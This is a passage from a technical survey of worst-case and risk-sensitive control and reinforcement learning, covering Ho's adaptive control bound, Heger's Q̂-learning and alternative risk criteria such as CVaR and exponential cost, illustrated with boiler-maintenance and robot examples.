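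where $a$ is constant and could be any number from $-\Delta$ to $\Delta$. The controller sees the state exactly and can apply a control of any size at no cost. The criterion is the largest distance from 0 that the state ever reaches. Ho proved that the lowest distance a controller can guarantee is exactly $1+\Delta$.

No controller can do better, as the first two steps show. The first disturbance can push the state to a distance of at least 1 from zero. The controller has learned nothing about $a$ at this point, because $a$ has multiplied only 0. Whatever control comes next, either $a=\Delta$ or $a=-\Delta$ moves the state in a direction that the control does not oppose. The second disturbance can add another 1, so the distance can reach at least $1+\Delta$.

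The optimal controller tracks the interval of values of $a$ consistent with the record, and acts as if $a$ were at its midpoint. If the interval has length $L$, the midpoint differs from $a$ by at most $L/2$, so the next state is at most $L|x|/2+1$ in size. A large state makes $a$ easier to measure, since one observed step narrows the interval to a length of at most $2/|x|$. Ho showed that $L|x|$ therefore never exceeds $2\Delta$, which gives the bound.

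With $\Delta=5$, suppose the first disturbance moves the state to 1. The midpoint of the possible values of $a$ is 0, so the controller does nothing. If the state then moves to 6, $a$ must be 5, and from then on the state stays within 1 of the target. If it moves to 4 instead, $a$ is between 3 and 5. The controller uses the midpoint, 4, and the next state is at most 5.

Ho also calculated what other approaches would cost.

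| Controller | Largest distance in the worst case | With $\Delta=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the interval | $1+\Delta$ | 6 |
| Midpoint, after an initial probe of size 1 | $1+2\Delta$ | 11 |
| Identify $a$ first, then fix the control law | at least $1+2\Delta$ | at least 11 |
| Always assume an endpoint of the interval | at least $4\Delta-1$ | at least 19 |

The third result holds for $\Delta\ge 1$. The distance is unbounded if the controller never uses a probe larger than 1 at a zero state, because disturbances can cancel smaller probes before the controller learns anything from them.

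The optimal controller in Ho's problem never probes, unlike the one in the motor example. In the motor example, disturbances give no information about $b$ unless the controller acts. In Ho's problem, a disturbance that moves the state also gives information about $a$, so probing is unnecessary and would only enlarge the state that the unknown $a$ multiplies. This result also depends on the criterion. Ho notes that when costs accumulate as energy, as in Rantzer's work, probing can be optimal even if the control carries no penalty and can move every state variable.

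A controller that is optimal for the peak can also perform poorly when disturbances are small. Suppose $\Delta=5$, the true value of $a$ is 1, and the only disturbance is an initial push of $1/6$. At each step the controller learns only that $a$ lies between $-5$ and 7, which it already knew, so it does nothing and the state stays at $1/6$ forever. The peak is far below 6, but the accumulated distance grows in proportion to time. A controller that knew $a$ would remove the offset in one step.

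The guaranteed peak depends on the width of the interval, not on how unstable the system is. If $a$ lies between 10 and 12, the guaranteed peak is 2, because the controller can cancel the part it knows. This result requires $a$ to stay constant. If $a$ can change at every step within $[-\Delta,\Delta]$, no controller can guarantee a finite peak once $\Delta$ is 1 or more. Ho's exact result does not extend to systems with several state variables. For $n$ variables, he conjectures that the guaranteed peak grows roughly as $\Delta^n$, since an opponent could force about one spike in each direction.

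## Heger's minimax reinforcement learning

Ho's controller is given the equation in which the number $a$ appears and the range of possible values of $a$, but not $a$ itself. A reinforcement learner usually has no model of the system. At each step it observes the current state, chooses an action, incurs a cost and moves to a new state, and it has to find a good policy from many such steps.

Heger pointed out that decision theory offered many alternatives to the expected-cost criterion, and that most reinforcement-learning researchers had not addressed them. As Ameloot (2016) recounts in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, Heger gave examples in which estimates of expected value are an unreliable basis for choosing actions. He gave two methods for applying the minimax criterion: dynamic programming for a decision-maker who knows the MDP, and Q̂-learning for one who does not.

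### Dynamic programming without probabilities

In Witsenhausen's recursion, the controller assumes the worst disturbance from a given set. In an MDP, the corresponding assumption is that the worst transition with non-zero probability will occur. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the largest discounted cost that can follow if the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to the best worst-case policy. It satisfies

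$$Q^*(s,a)=\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\big[\,c(s,a,s')+\gamma\min_b Q^*(s',b)\,\big].$$

To find $Q^*$, one can start with zeros and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. In the boiler example, last winter's result has no effect on costs, so $Q^*$ has only two values, one for servicing and one for skipping. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value for servicing rises from 10 to 19, then 27.1, and approaches 100. The value for skipping approaches 190, which is the cost of a failure this winter plus the discounted cost of servicing the boiler every year after.

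| Criterion | Service this year | Skip this year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost | 19 | 10 |
| Worst discounted cost | 100 | 190 |

(Each row assumes the best later choices under its own criterion.) Only the first row depends on the probability of failure.

### The learning rule

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the values in the first row from experience. The learner stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, paying $c$ and arriving in $s'$, it changes that number to

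$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\,c+\gamma\min_b Q(s',b)\,\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is a new estimate of the total cost, made up of the cost just incurred and the stored value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the new estimate.

Q̂-learning uses the same new estimate but keeps whichever number is larger:

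$$\hat Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;\max\big\{\hat Q(s,a),\;\; c+\gamma\min_b \hat Q(s',b)\big\}.$$

A learner can estimate a maximum without a learning rate or a count of how often anything happens. If the new estimate is higher than the stored value, the stored value was too low, and otherwise the observation adds nothing. Estimating an average requires a learning rate because each observation is only one sample, and giving it full weight would erase all the earlier ones.

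A learner that works with rewards rather than costs must keep the smaller of the old value and the new estimate, while still choosing the action with the highest value. Ameloot notes that if the learner keeps the larger one by mistake, an action that once gave a high reward retains its high value forever, so the learner continues to choose it however often it turns out badly.

Suppose the boiler's owner follows Q̂-learning, starts with both values at 0, always picks the action with the lower value, and services the boiler if the values are equal. Suppose also that the first failure comes in year 81.

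| Year | Action and result | $\hat Q$ for servicing | $\hat Q$ for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Service | 10 | 0 |
| 2 to 80 | Skip, boiler survives | 10 | 0 |
| 81 | Skip, boiler fails | 10 | 100 |
| 82 | Service | 19 | 100 |
| 83 | Service | 27.1 | 100 |
| Later | Service | approaches 100 | 100 |

For 79 winters, the value for skipping stays at 0, as it would if the boiler could never fail. The first failure raises it to 100, and the owner never skips again, because the value for servicing approaches 100 from below. Under Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, the same failure would raise the value for skipping from 0 to only 10, and each later winter of skipping without a failure would lower it again.

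The final value for skipping, 100, is below its true worst-case cost of 190. It would reach 190 only if the owner kept skipping and had at least one more failure. The policy is still correct, because a value of 100 is enough to rule out skipping.

### Why the values must start low

Q̂-learning can raise a value but never lower it. If both values in the boiler example started at 500, servicing would produce a new estimate of only $10+0.9\times500=460$, so its stored value would stay at 500 forever, five times the correct value. The owner would still service the boiler every year, but only because of the rule for ties. If only the value for servicing started at 500, the learner would stop skipping the service only after several failures.

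Starting with low values avoids the problem. If no stored value is above its true value, the new estimate $c+\gamma\min_b\hat Q(s',b)$ is at most $c+\gamma\min_b Q^*(s',b)$. Since $Q^*(s,a)$ is the maximum of the latter expression over all possible transitions, no stored value is above its true value after the update either. Zero is a suitable starting value if no cost is negative. If the lowest possible cost is $c_{\min}<0$, a safe choice is $c_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the total discounted cost of incurring $c_{\min}$ at every step.

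Low initial values also help with exploration. A Q-learner that always picks the action with the lowest value can have bad luck with a good action early on and never try it again, so designers usually make it choose at random some of the time. Under Q̂-learning, bad luck cannot push a value above the true worst-case cost, so the learner abandons an action only when its worst case is higher than the current value of another action. The learner can therefore always pick the action with the lowest value and still end up with a minimax policy in the states it keeps visiting, even if the values of some rejected actions never become accurate.

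All of this depends on correct observations. Suppose the value for servicing has nearly reached 100 when someone enters the price of a service as 410 instead of 10. The new estimate is about $410+0.9\times100=500$, and the rule keeps it. The owner now skips, because the value for skipping is only 100. Each failure raises that value, first to 190, then to 271, and so on. The owner goes back to servicing only after the sixth failure, which takes the value above 500. At one failure per hundred winters, the typing error leads to about 600 years of the wrong policy. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise its value for servicing by only about 40, and later correct entries would gradually remove the error.

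Random noise in the costs can cause a similar problem even without a mistake. If the price of a boiler service is normally distributed, it has no upper limit, and the stored value gradually rises for as long as the learner keeps servicing the boiler. Servicing then has an infinite worst-case cost, however slightly the price varies, so the minimax criterion rules it out. An engineer using Q̂-learning would have to cap the recorded costs, and the cap would largely determine the policy.

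### Disasters that take more than one step

The boiler's owner pays for a failure in the same step in which it happens, but in many problems the cost comes later. Suppose a delivery robot can cross an icy bridge at a cost of 1 or take a detour at a cost of 10. On the bridge it has a 0.01 chance of sliding into the river, in which case it needs a tow that costs 50 in the next step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the worst cost of the bridge is $1+0.9\times50=46$, so the minimax policy takes the detour, even though the expected cost of the bridge is only 1.45.

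| Trip | $\hat Q$ for bridge | $\hat Q$ for detour | $\hat Q$ for tow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bridge, no accident | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Bridge, first accident | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Bridge, no accident | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Bridge, second accident | 46 | 10 | 50 |

The first accident does not change the value for the bridge, because when the robot slides, it has not yet learned that being in the river is expensive. It learns this one step later, when it pays for the tow. It needs a second slide to connect the bridge with the cost of the river. If the large cost came three steps after the slide instead of one, the robot would need four accidents.

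This delay comes from updating only one value after each step, not from the minimax criterion. If the robot kept a list of every transition it had seen and reran the dynamic programming over that list after each trip, it would avoid the bridge after one accident. An expected-cost learner would also need to count how often each transition occurred, but a minimax learner needs only the list.

### Convergence and the general proof

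The values in Q̂-learning only rise and never exceed their true values, so they converge. To show that they converge to the true values, we can look at the worst transition for a state and action. The true value of that state and action is $c+\gamma V^*(s')$, where $V^*(s')$ is the lowest true value in the new state $s'$. After this transition occurs, the stored value is at least the same expression computed with the stored values for $s'$. The gap between the true and stored values is therefore at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap in the table.

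A round ends once the worst transition has occurred at least once for every state-action pair. Each round multiplies the largest gap by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$, 44 rounds reduce it to less than one per cent of its initial size. The number of steps in a round depends on how rare the worst transitions are.

Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, gave a proof that covers Q-learning, worst-case problems and two-player games together. They observed that these problems differ only in how they summarise the values of the possible next states and of the available actions. Their generalised Bellman equation, restated in costs, is

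$$V^*(s)=\bigotimes_a\Big(c(s,a)+\gamma\bigoplus_{s'}V^*(s')\Big),$$

where $\bigoplus$ stands for the summary over next states and $\bigotimes$ for the summary over actions.

| Problem | Summary over next states | Summary over actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost MDP | probability-weighted average | minimum |
| Worst-case MDP | maximum over possible next states | minimum |
| Game in which two players alternate | probability-weighted average | minimum or maximum, depending on who moves |

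The equation has exactly one solution if $\gamma$ is below 1 and both summaries are *non-expansions*, meaning that changing each of the numbers by at most some amount changes the summary by no more than that amount. Averages with fixed weights, medians, minima and maxima are all non-expansions. The mode (the most common value) is not, and neither is the Boltzmann-weighted average, which some learning programs use to give more weight to better actions.

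A learner cannot apply the equation directly, because it sees one transition at a time and updates values that depend on other, still inaccurate values. Littman and Szepesvári's main theorem separates these two difficulties. Under certain conditions on the updates, it is enough to show that the learner would reach the right answer if it already had the correct values for all next states. For Q-learning, the remaining task is to estimate an average from random samples, a problem statisticians had solved in the 1950s. For Q̂-learning, the remaining task is almost trivial, because the highest observed total equals the highest possible total once the worst transition has occurred. Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, included risk-sensitive learning among the theorem's applications.

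The two learning rules need the following conditions.

| | Q-learning | Q̂-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | any | no higher than the true values |
| Learning rates $\alpha_t$ for each state and action | $\sum\alpha_t=\infty$ and $\sum\alpha_t^2<\infty$ | none |
| Costs | finite mean and variance | bounded |
| Experience | every action in every state, infinitely often | every possible transition, infinitely often |

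The first condition on the learning rates allows the values to move as far as they need to, and the second makes the effects of chance die out. A rate of $1/n$ at the $n$th update satisfies both, but a fixed rate does not. In an MDP, the two requirements in the last row are equivalent, although the one for Q̂-learning looks stricter, because if a learner takes an action infinitely often, every transition with non-zero probability also occurs infinitely often, with probability 1.

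### Acting on inaccurate values

A table with one entry for each state and action is impractical for most real problems. A program that plays a board game or steers a vehicle has to approximate the values, for example with a neural network, and the proofs of convergence no longer apply. The designer then wants to know how much a policy can lose because of inaccurate values.

For expected cost, the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) give a standard answer. If the estimated cost from each state is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable cost, and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best according to these estimates and the model, the resulting policy costs at most

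$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

more than the optimum. In *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, Heger (1996) generalised the analysis of such losses to minimax problems, added new results for expected cost and showed how the two kinds of problem are related.

The bound above also holds for the minimax criterion. Its derivation only requires that an error of $\varepsilon$ in all later costs changes the value of an action by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, which is true for both maximums and averages. If the errors are in the stored action values, as in Q-learning or Q̂-learning, the factor is $2/(1-\gamma)$ under both criteria. With $\gamma=0.9$, the extra cost can be up to 20 times the error.

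The boiler example shows that this factor cannot be improved. Suppose the errors are just large enough to make the two actions look equally good, and the owner then chooses the wrong one every year.

| | Expected cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| True value of servicing | 19 | 100 |
| True value of skipping | 10 | 190 |
| Error in each value that makes them equal | 4.5 | 45 |
| Extra cost of the wrong choice every year | 90 | 900 |

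In both columns, the extra cost is exactly 20 times the error, but the error needed to cause a wrong choice differs between the criteria. A minimax owner whose values are off by 10 still makes the right choice, while an expected-cost owner with the same error may not. In other problems, minimax is the more sensitive criterion, because the error needed depends on the gap between the best action and the next best.

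Q̂-learning with a table has a small advantage here. Its values are never too high, so errors cannot both make a good action look worse and make a bad one look better. This halves the factor to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 in the example. A neural network loses this advantage, because adjusting it for one state also changes its values for others and may push some above their true values. Q̂-learning does not correct these errors, because its update target is never lower than the current value.

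### Outcomes that keep swapping

Averages are most reliable when probabilities stay the same over time. Ameloot, a researcher at Hasselt University, simulated a case where they change. The learner has two actions. Action $a$ always has a cost of $-1$ (a reward of 1). Action $b$ has a cost of $-5$ the first 800 times the learner uses it, 10 the next 800 times, then $-5$ again, and so on. He ran ordinary Q-learning with a fixed learning rate of 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.5, and made the learner alternate between the two actions.

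The value for $b$ never settled. Under the update rule, it should approach $-10$ by the end of each good period and 9 by the end of each bad one, while the value for $a$ moves between $-6$ and $-2$. When a bad period begins, $b$ looks worse than $a$ after two uses, and when a good period begins, it looks better again after five. The learner's estimate for $b$ therefore depends almost entirely on the last few results.

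Ameloot did not simulate Q̂-learning, but its behavior is easy to work out. If both actions start at a safe value of $-10$, the value for $b$ stays at $-10$ through the first good period. The first cost of 10 raises it to 5, and it never falls again. The value for $a$ stays below $-2$, so a learner that picks the action with the lowest value never returns to $b$.

This simulation is a stronger argument against fixed learning rates than against expected cost. Over a full cycle, $b$ costs 2.5 on average and $a$ costs $-1$, so the expected-cost and worst-case criteria both favor $a$. A learner that averaged all of $b$'s costs with equal weight would also abandon $b$, but only after 291 costs of 10, because the 800 good results would at first outweigh the bad ones. A learner that remembers the maximum needs only one bad result. If the bad cost were 1 instead of 10, $b$ would cost $-2$ on average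 and be the better action by expected cost, but Q̂-learning would still abandon it after two bad results.

Ameloot gave three reasons for not solving the problem with a learning rate that shrinks over time. A learner that finds it harder and harder to learn may be a poor model of an animal, the right rate of decrease is difficult to find in practice, and random fluctuations still affect the values at any given time. Q̂-learning avoids all three problems. It also does not require $b$'s outcomes to have fixed probabilities, as long as the worst outcome occurs at least once while the learner is using $b$.

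His own method, A-learning, distinguishes costs only by whether an action produces an aversive signal, such as pain or damage. The learner also sees only certain features of each state. It starts with a list of every feature-action pair, and in any state it may take an action that the list pairs with at least one of the features present. If the action produces an aversive signal, or leads to a state where the list allows no action, the learner deletes that action's pairs with all features of the previous state and restarts from one of the task's starting states.

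The list can only get shorter, so it must eventually stop changing. Ameloot calls a set of combinations a *strategy* if following it never leads to an aversive signal or a dead end. He proved that if a strategy exists for a starting state, A-learning never deletes any part of it. He also proved that if the final list still allows an action in a starting state, every later attempt from that state avoids aversive signals.

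One of Heger's examples is a robot on a grid that must reach a target before time runs out. Moves along the rows and columns are reliable, but a diagonal move may take the robot to any of three squares. The robot sees only the direction and distance to the target and the time left. Heger proved that a strategy exists for every problem of this type if the time limit exceeds the distance to any target.

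The features have to be well chosen, however. If a robot's only feature is "there is something ahead" and it once drives forward into a wall, it will never again drive forward towards anything, not even a curtain across an open doorway. The worst case covers all states that look alike to the robot, so poor perception makes it more cautious. It may have no permitted action left, even if a robot with better sensors could do the task safely.

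### Q̂-learning and minimax-Q

Q̂-learning is easy to confuse with *minimax-Q*, a rule for two-player games that Michael Littman published in the same year. In minimax-Q, the maximum is over the moves of an opponent whose gain is the learner's loss. The rule still weights chance events, such as the roll of a die, by their probabilities, and like Q-learning it needs a learning rate to average over them. It stores a value for each pair of learner and opponent actions.

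The boiler's owner faces no opponent, so minimax-Q would be the same as ordinary Q-learning, and the owner would learn to skip the service. Q̂-learning treats the random failure as if an opponent had chosen it.

The two rules can also give different answers when there is an opponent. In the thruster example, the thruster can fire only left or right, $u=\pm1$, against an opposing push $w=\pm1$, with a cost of $|u+w|$. Q̂-learning stores one value per action, and once it has seen both pushes, each value is at least 2 for a single round. Minimax-Q stores a value for each of the four combinations, so it can discover that choosing the action by coin toss lowers the expected cost to 1. If the players move in turn and chance plays no part, as in chess, randomising doesn't help and both rules aim at the same values, but Q̂-learning reaches them only if the opponent has played the most damaging replies.

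### What the guarantee covers

Once its values have converged, Q̂-learning gives a policy whose total discounted cost from state $s$ cannot exceed $\min_b Q^*(s,b)$, whichever possible transitions occur. This guarantee holds only if the learner has seen every transition that matters, recorded its costs correctly, and continues to face the same set of possible transitions.

It does not cover the period of learning. The boiler's owner learned that skipping was dangerous when the boiler failed, and the delivery robot had to slide into the river twice. Ameloot's learner needs someone to return it to a starting state after each aversive signal. In his example, a robot learning to avoid pits may need a human supervisor to lift it out of one.

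Until they converge, the stored values also give no upper bound on the cost, because they approach the true worst-case costs from below. Each is only the worst result the learner can infer from what it has seen so far. A safety engineer would need an upper bound, and finding one requires knowing which transitions are impossible. Experience alone cannot establish that, because a transition that has never been observed may still be possible. Ameloot makes a related point about A-learning, which has no stopping condition because in general nobody can tell whether the learner has explored enough.

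A guarantee can also be true but useless in practice. Suppose a robot is three moves from its charger, every minute away from the charger costs 1, and each move has a 0.01 chance of leaving the robot where it is. With $\gamma=0.9$, the expected cost of driving to the charger is about 2.7, compared with 10 for staying put. In the worst case, every move fails forever, so driving also costs 10. Q̂-learning converges to 10 for both, so the minimax criterion gives the robot no reason to move. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* describes the worst-case criterion as "typically too restrictive". A criterion that ignored sufficiently improbable outcomes would favor driving.

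## Criteria between the average and the worst case

In 2003, Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a stochastic cliff world and found behaviour similar to that of the robot with no reason to drive to its charger. In this kind of task, a learner has to cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff, and its moves do not always have the intended result. According to García and Fernández, the learner always took the action with the best stored value, did not reach the goal, and was so pessimistic that the method could do more harm than good. It failed probably because every route to the goal included a square from which a slip could end in a fall. The worst case of every route would then be a fall, so the minimax criterion would favour staying away from the edge permanently.

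Several criteria give rare disasters more weight than the expected-cost criterion does, without treating them as certain.

### Guarding against bad actions

Gaskett's own proposal, β-pessimistic Q-learning, changes one part of ordinary Q-learning. The new estimate no longer assumes that the learner will take the best action in the next state. It mixes the best and the worst:

$$c+\gamma\Big[(1-\beta)\min_b Q(s',b)+\beta\max_b Q(s',b)\Big].$$

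With $\beta=0$, this is Q-learning. García and Fernández report that in the cliff world with $\beta=0.5$, the learner was about as pessimistic as under Q̂-learning but reached the goal in some cases.

García and Fernández misleadingly describe $\beta=1$ as the minimax algorithm. Gaskett's rule takes the maximum over the learner's own later actions, whereas Q̂-learning takes it over the results of chance. In the boiler example, next year's mixture is the same whatever the owner does this year. Servicing therefore always scores 9 more than skipping, which is the difference between their expected costs, so the owner skips the service for every value of $\beta$, including 1.

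The rule can also be more pessimistic than Q̂-learning. Suppose a robot can walk along a cliff path in four perfectly reliable steps, each costing 1. From any square on the path it could also step off the edge, at a cost of 100. The expected cost and the worst-case cost of walking the path are both 4. Without discounting, Gaskett's rule gives a cost of 30.5 for $\beta=0.1$ and 89.4 for $\beta=0.5$, because it includes the possibility that the robot will choose to step off at each later square.

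That assumption makes sense if something other than the learner may take control. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar rule for systems such as power grids, where an attacker may take over a component. The designer supplies the probability of a takeover. The learner can prepare for one without experiencing it, because its stored values already indicate which action would do the most damage. If the robot on the cliff path really has a 0.1 chance of being hijacked at each later square, its correct expected cost is 30.5. Klima and colleagues prove that the learned values converge to the correct ones for a fixed takeover probability, and to those of ordinary Q-learning if the probability shrinks to zero. The rule can also represent random failures.

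### Exponential cost

To guard against bad luck rather than bad actions, a decision-maker can exaggerate high costs before averaging. The exponential or *risk-sensitive* criterion, which Howard and Matheson applied to MDPs in 1972, ranks options by

$$J_\theta=\frac1\theta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big],$$

where $C$ is the total cost and $\theta>0$ sets the aversion to risk. The logarithm and the division by $\theta$ convert the result back into units of cost, so a certain cost of 10 scores 10 for every $\theta$. For small $\theta$, the score is close to the expected cost plus $\theta/2$ times the variance. Option B, skipping the service, has an expected cost of 1 and a variance of 99.

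| $\theta$ | Exponential score of B | Expected cost plus $\theta/2$ times variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.039 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 95 | 50.5 |

Option A, servicing the boiler, is preferable when $\theta$ is above about 0.039. The right value of $\theta$ depends on the unit of money, so an owner who counts in cents instead of euros has to divide it by 100.

García and Fernández object that methods of this type equate risk with variance. The last column shows that this is roughly true only for small $\theta$. Variance also counts unexpectedly low costs the same as unexpectedly high ones. An option that costs 100 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise has the same variance as B, but at $\theta=0.1$ its exponential score is only 0.9 above its expected cost, while B's is 53 above.

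As $\theta$ grows, the criterion approaches the minimax criterion. Coraluppi and Marcus establish this for problems with a finite number of steps, using a version of a result known as the Varadhan–Laplace lemma. The simplest case needs only two bounds. If the worst cost is $M$ and has probability $p$, the average of $e^{\theta C}$ is at least $p\,e^{\theta M}$ and at most $e^{\theta M}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\theta$ gives

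$$M-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac1p\;\le\; J_\theta\;\le\; M,$$

and the gap between the two bounds vanishes as $\theta$ increases.

The lower bound also shows that probability matters little when $\theta$ is large. At $\theta=1$, reducing the boiler's chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million lowers B's score only from 95 to 86. The owner would still pay for the service unless the chance of failure were below about $10^{-39}$.

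### Averaging the worst outcomes, or ignoring them

*Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction $\varphi$ of outcomes. With $\varphi=1$ it is the expected cost. For option B, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes consist of the 1 per cent in which the boiler fails and 4 per cent in which it survives, so the average cost is $100\times0.01/0.05=20$. B's CVaR is $1/\varphi$ when $\varphi$ is at least 0.01, and 100 below that, so option A is preferable when $\varphi$ is below 10 per cent. CVaR is also the highest expected cost among models that multiply no outcome's probability by more than $1/\varphi$, which connects this criterion with uncertainty about the model.

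When there are several steps, CVaR can favour one choice in advance and another when the time comes to act. Suppose the owner uses a fraction of 5 per cent, and before the boiler decision there is a 5 per cent chance of a storm that does 200 of damage. The worst 5 per cent of outcomes are then the ones with a storm, because a boiler failure alone costs only 100. A plan to skip the service after a storm has a CVaR of 201, and a plan to pay for it has a CVaR of 210, so the owner plans to skip. If the storm comes and the owner recalculates CVaR for the remaining costs alone, skipping gives 20 and servicing gives 10. The owner must either keep to a plan that CVaR now ranks as worse or change it without having learned anything new about the boiler. The exponential criterion avoids this problem if there is no discounting, because past damage multiplies $e^{\theta C}$ by the same factor for every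 option.

Heger's α-value is a simpler criterion, which García and Fernández treat as an extension of worst-case control. It is the worst cost that remains after the decision-maker ignores bad outcomes whose combined probability is below $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the stranded robot can ignore the 0.03 chance that at least one of its three moves fails. It then has a reason to move, because driving to the charger has an α-value of 2.7, compared with 10 for staying put.

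For the boiler, the α-value of B is 0 if $\alpha$ is above 0.01 and 100 otherwise. The size of the ignored cost makes no difference, so with $\alpha=0.05$ the owner would skip the service even if a failure cost a million. CVaR with the same fraction would put the cost of skipping at 200,000. The α-value is therefore a poor guide when the unlikely outcomes matter most, but it may suit problems like the robot's, where those outcomes are only longer and longer delays.

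### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

These criteria are harder to learn from experience than expected cost. García and Fernández wrote in 2015 that little reinforcement-learning research used the exponential criterion, with Borkar's work a notable exception. A method by Morimura and colleagues estimated the whole distribution of costs, so it could use CVaR, but it had proved effective only in an MDP with 14 states.

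Mihatsch and Neuneier chose a criterion that fits the learning rule. They modified Q-learning to give prediction errors, the gaps between each new estimate and the stored value, more weight when the outcome is worse than predicted. The learner multiplies an error by $1+\kappa$ if the cost is higher than predicted and by $1-\kappa$ if it is lower, with $\kappa$ between $-1$ and 1. If $\kappa$ is negative, the learner seeks risk.

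For a single decision, B's value settles at the number $q$ where the upward and downward corrections balance:

$$0.01\,(1+\kappa)(100-q)=0.99\,(1-\kappa)\,q.$$

With $\kappa=0$ the solution is 1, the expected cost. With $\kappa=5/6$ it is 10, and option A becomes preferable for any larger $\kappa$. An upward error then has eleven times the weight of a downward one, so the owner in effect treats the odds of a failure as 1:9 instead of 1:99. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, $q$ approaches the worst cost of 100. At $\kappa=1$ the values could only rise, as in Q̂-learning, but for any smaller $\kappa$ a value that is too high can still fall, so the effect of a typing error is not permanent, though recovery may be slow.

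The next table gives the settings at which servicing becomes preferable, for the original boiler and for one with a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

| Criterion | Failure probability 0.01 | Failure probability 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential cost | $\theta$ above 0.039 | $\theta$ above 0.15 |
| CVaR | $\varphi$ below 0.1 | $\varphi$ below 0.00001 |
| α-value | $\alpha$ at most 0.01 | $\alpha$ at most 0.000001 |
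| Asymmetric weights | $\kappa$ above 0.83 | $\kappa$ above 0.99998 |
| Minimax | always | always |

An owner who wants to service the first boiler but not the second can use any of the first four criteria. The exponential criterion leaves the least room for error, because its threshold rises only fourfold when the probability falls by a factor of ten thousand.

### A cap on the worst cost

Coraluppi and Marcus doubt that the exponential criterion is a good compromise between expected cost and minimax, although these are its two limits. They give an example with three actions.

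| Action | Possible costs | Expected cost | Worst cost | Exponential score, $\theta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.050 |
| 2 | 1.01 with probability 0.98, otherwise 0.01 or 2.01 with equal chances | 1.01 | 2.01 | 1.011 |
| 3 | 1.02 for certain | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.020 |

Action 1 is best under the expected-cost criterion, and action 3 is best under the minimax criterion. Under the exponential criterion, action 2 is best for $\theta$ between about 0.02 and 0.93, although action 1 has a lower expected cost and a lower worst cost than action 2. An engineer who raises $\theta$ from zero to get a safer controller would at first slightly increase the worst cost.

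This objection is valid only for someone who cares only about the expected cost and the worst cost. Compared with action 1, action 2 adds 0.01 to every possible cost but reduces the chance of a cost of about 2 from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Many people would consider that a good trade, and the exponential criterion accounts for it because it uses the whole distribution.

Coraluppi and Marcus propose instead to cap the worst cost and choose the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that respect the cap. No other policy does better on one of the two measures without doing worse on the other, and every policy with this property is the solution for some cap. Raising the cap can never increase the expected cost. Randomising between two policies doesn't help, because the resulting policy has the higher of their two worst costs and an average of their expected costs.

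The controller must, however, keep track of what it has already spent, because the right action depends on past costs as well as the present state. Suppose the boiler's owner has a discount factor of 0.9 and caps the total discounted cost at 200. The owner can skip the first service because, even if the boiler fails, servicing it every year afterwards keeps the total to 190. If it does fail that winter, the owner must pay for the next 20 services before skipping another. If it survives for 16 winters, discounting has shrunk all possible later costs so much that the owner never has to service it again.

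The cap is still a worst-case criterion. For a single decision with a cap below 100, the owner has to pay for the service even if the chance of failure is one in a million. The method is most useful when a particular loss is unacceptable at any probability, for example because the owner could not pay the bill.

### Discounting and policies that change over time

Coraluppi and Marcus also state that, with discounted costs and an endless future, neither the exponential nor the minimax criterion generally has an optimal *stationary* policy, one that applies the same rule every year. This is correct for the exponential criterion. A cost $t$ years away enters the formula as $\theta\gamma^t c_t$, which has the same effect on the choice as lowering $\theta$ to $\theta\gamma^t$. A boiler owner with $\theta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$ would plan to pay for three services and then stop, even though the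 boiler is unchanged, because $\theta\gamma^t$ falls from 0.041 in the third winter to 0.036 in the fourth, below the threshold of 0.039. But if the owner restarts the calculation with $\theta=0.05$ when the fourth winter comes, they will want the service after all.

For the minimax criterion, the statement appears to be wrong if the decision-maker can observe the state. The lowest guaranteed cost from each state, $W(s)=\min_a Q^*(s,a)$ in the notation of Heger's dynamic programming, satisfies

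$$W(s)=\min_a\;\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\big[c(s,a,s')+\gamma W(s')\big],$$

with the same function $W$ on both sides. Suppose the decision-maker always takes the action that achieves the minimum. Applying the equation $n$ times shows that the cost of the first $n$ steps plus $\gamma^n W$ of the state reached is at most $W(s)$, and the last term vanishes as $n$ grows. The rule is thus stationary and achieves the guarantee.

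Later in their paper, Coraluppi and Marcus give essentially this equation as a special case of a more general formulation, which they introduce to obtain stationary policies. When the state is observed, the ordinary discounted minimax problem already has that form. Letting $\theta$ grow without limit leads to the same conclusion, because discounting leaves infinite risk aversion infinite. An owner who follows the minimax criterion can therefore use one fixed rule, without planning 66 years ahead. If the state is hidden, the rule must also account for the cost-to-come.

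The exponential criterion can also have a stationary solution if the discount factor moves outside the logarithm:

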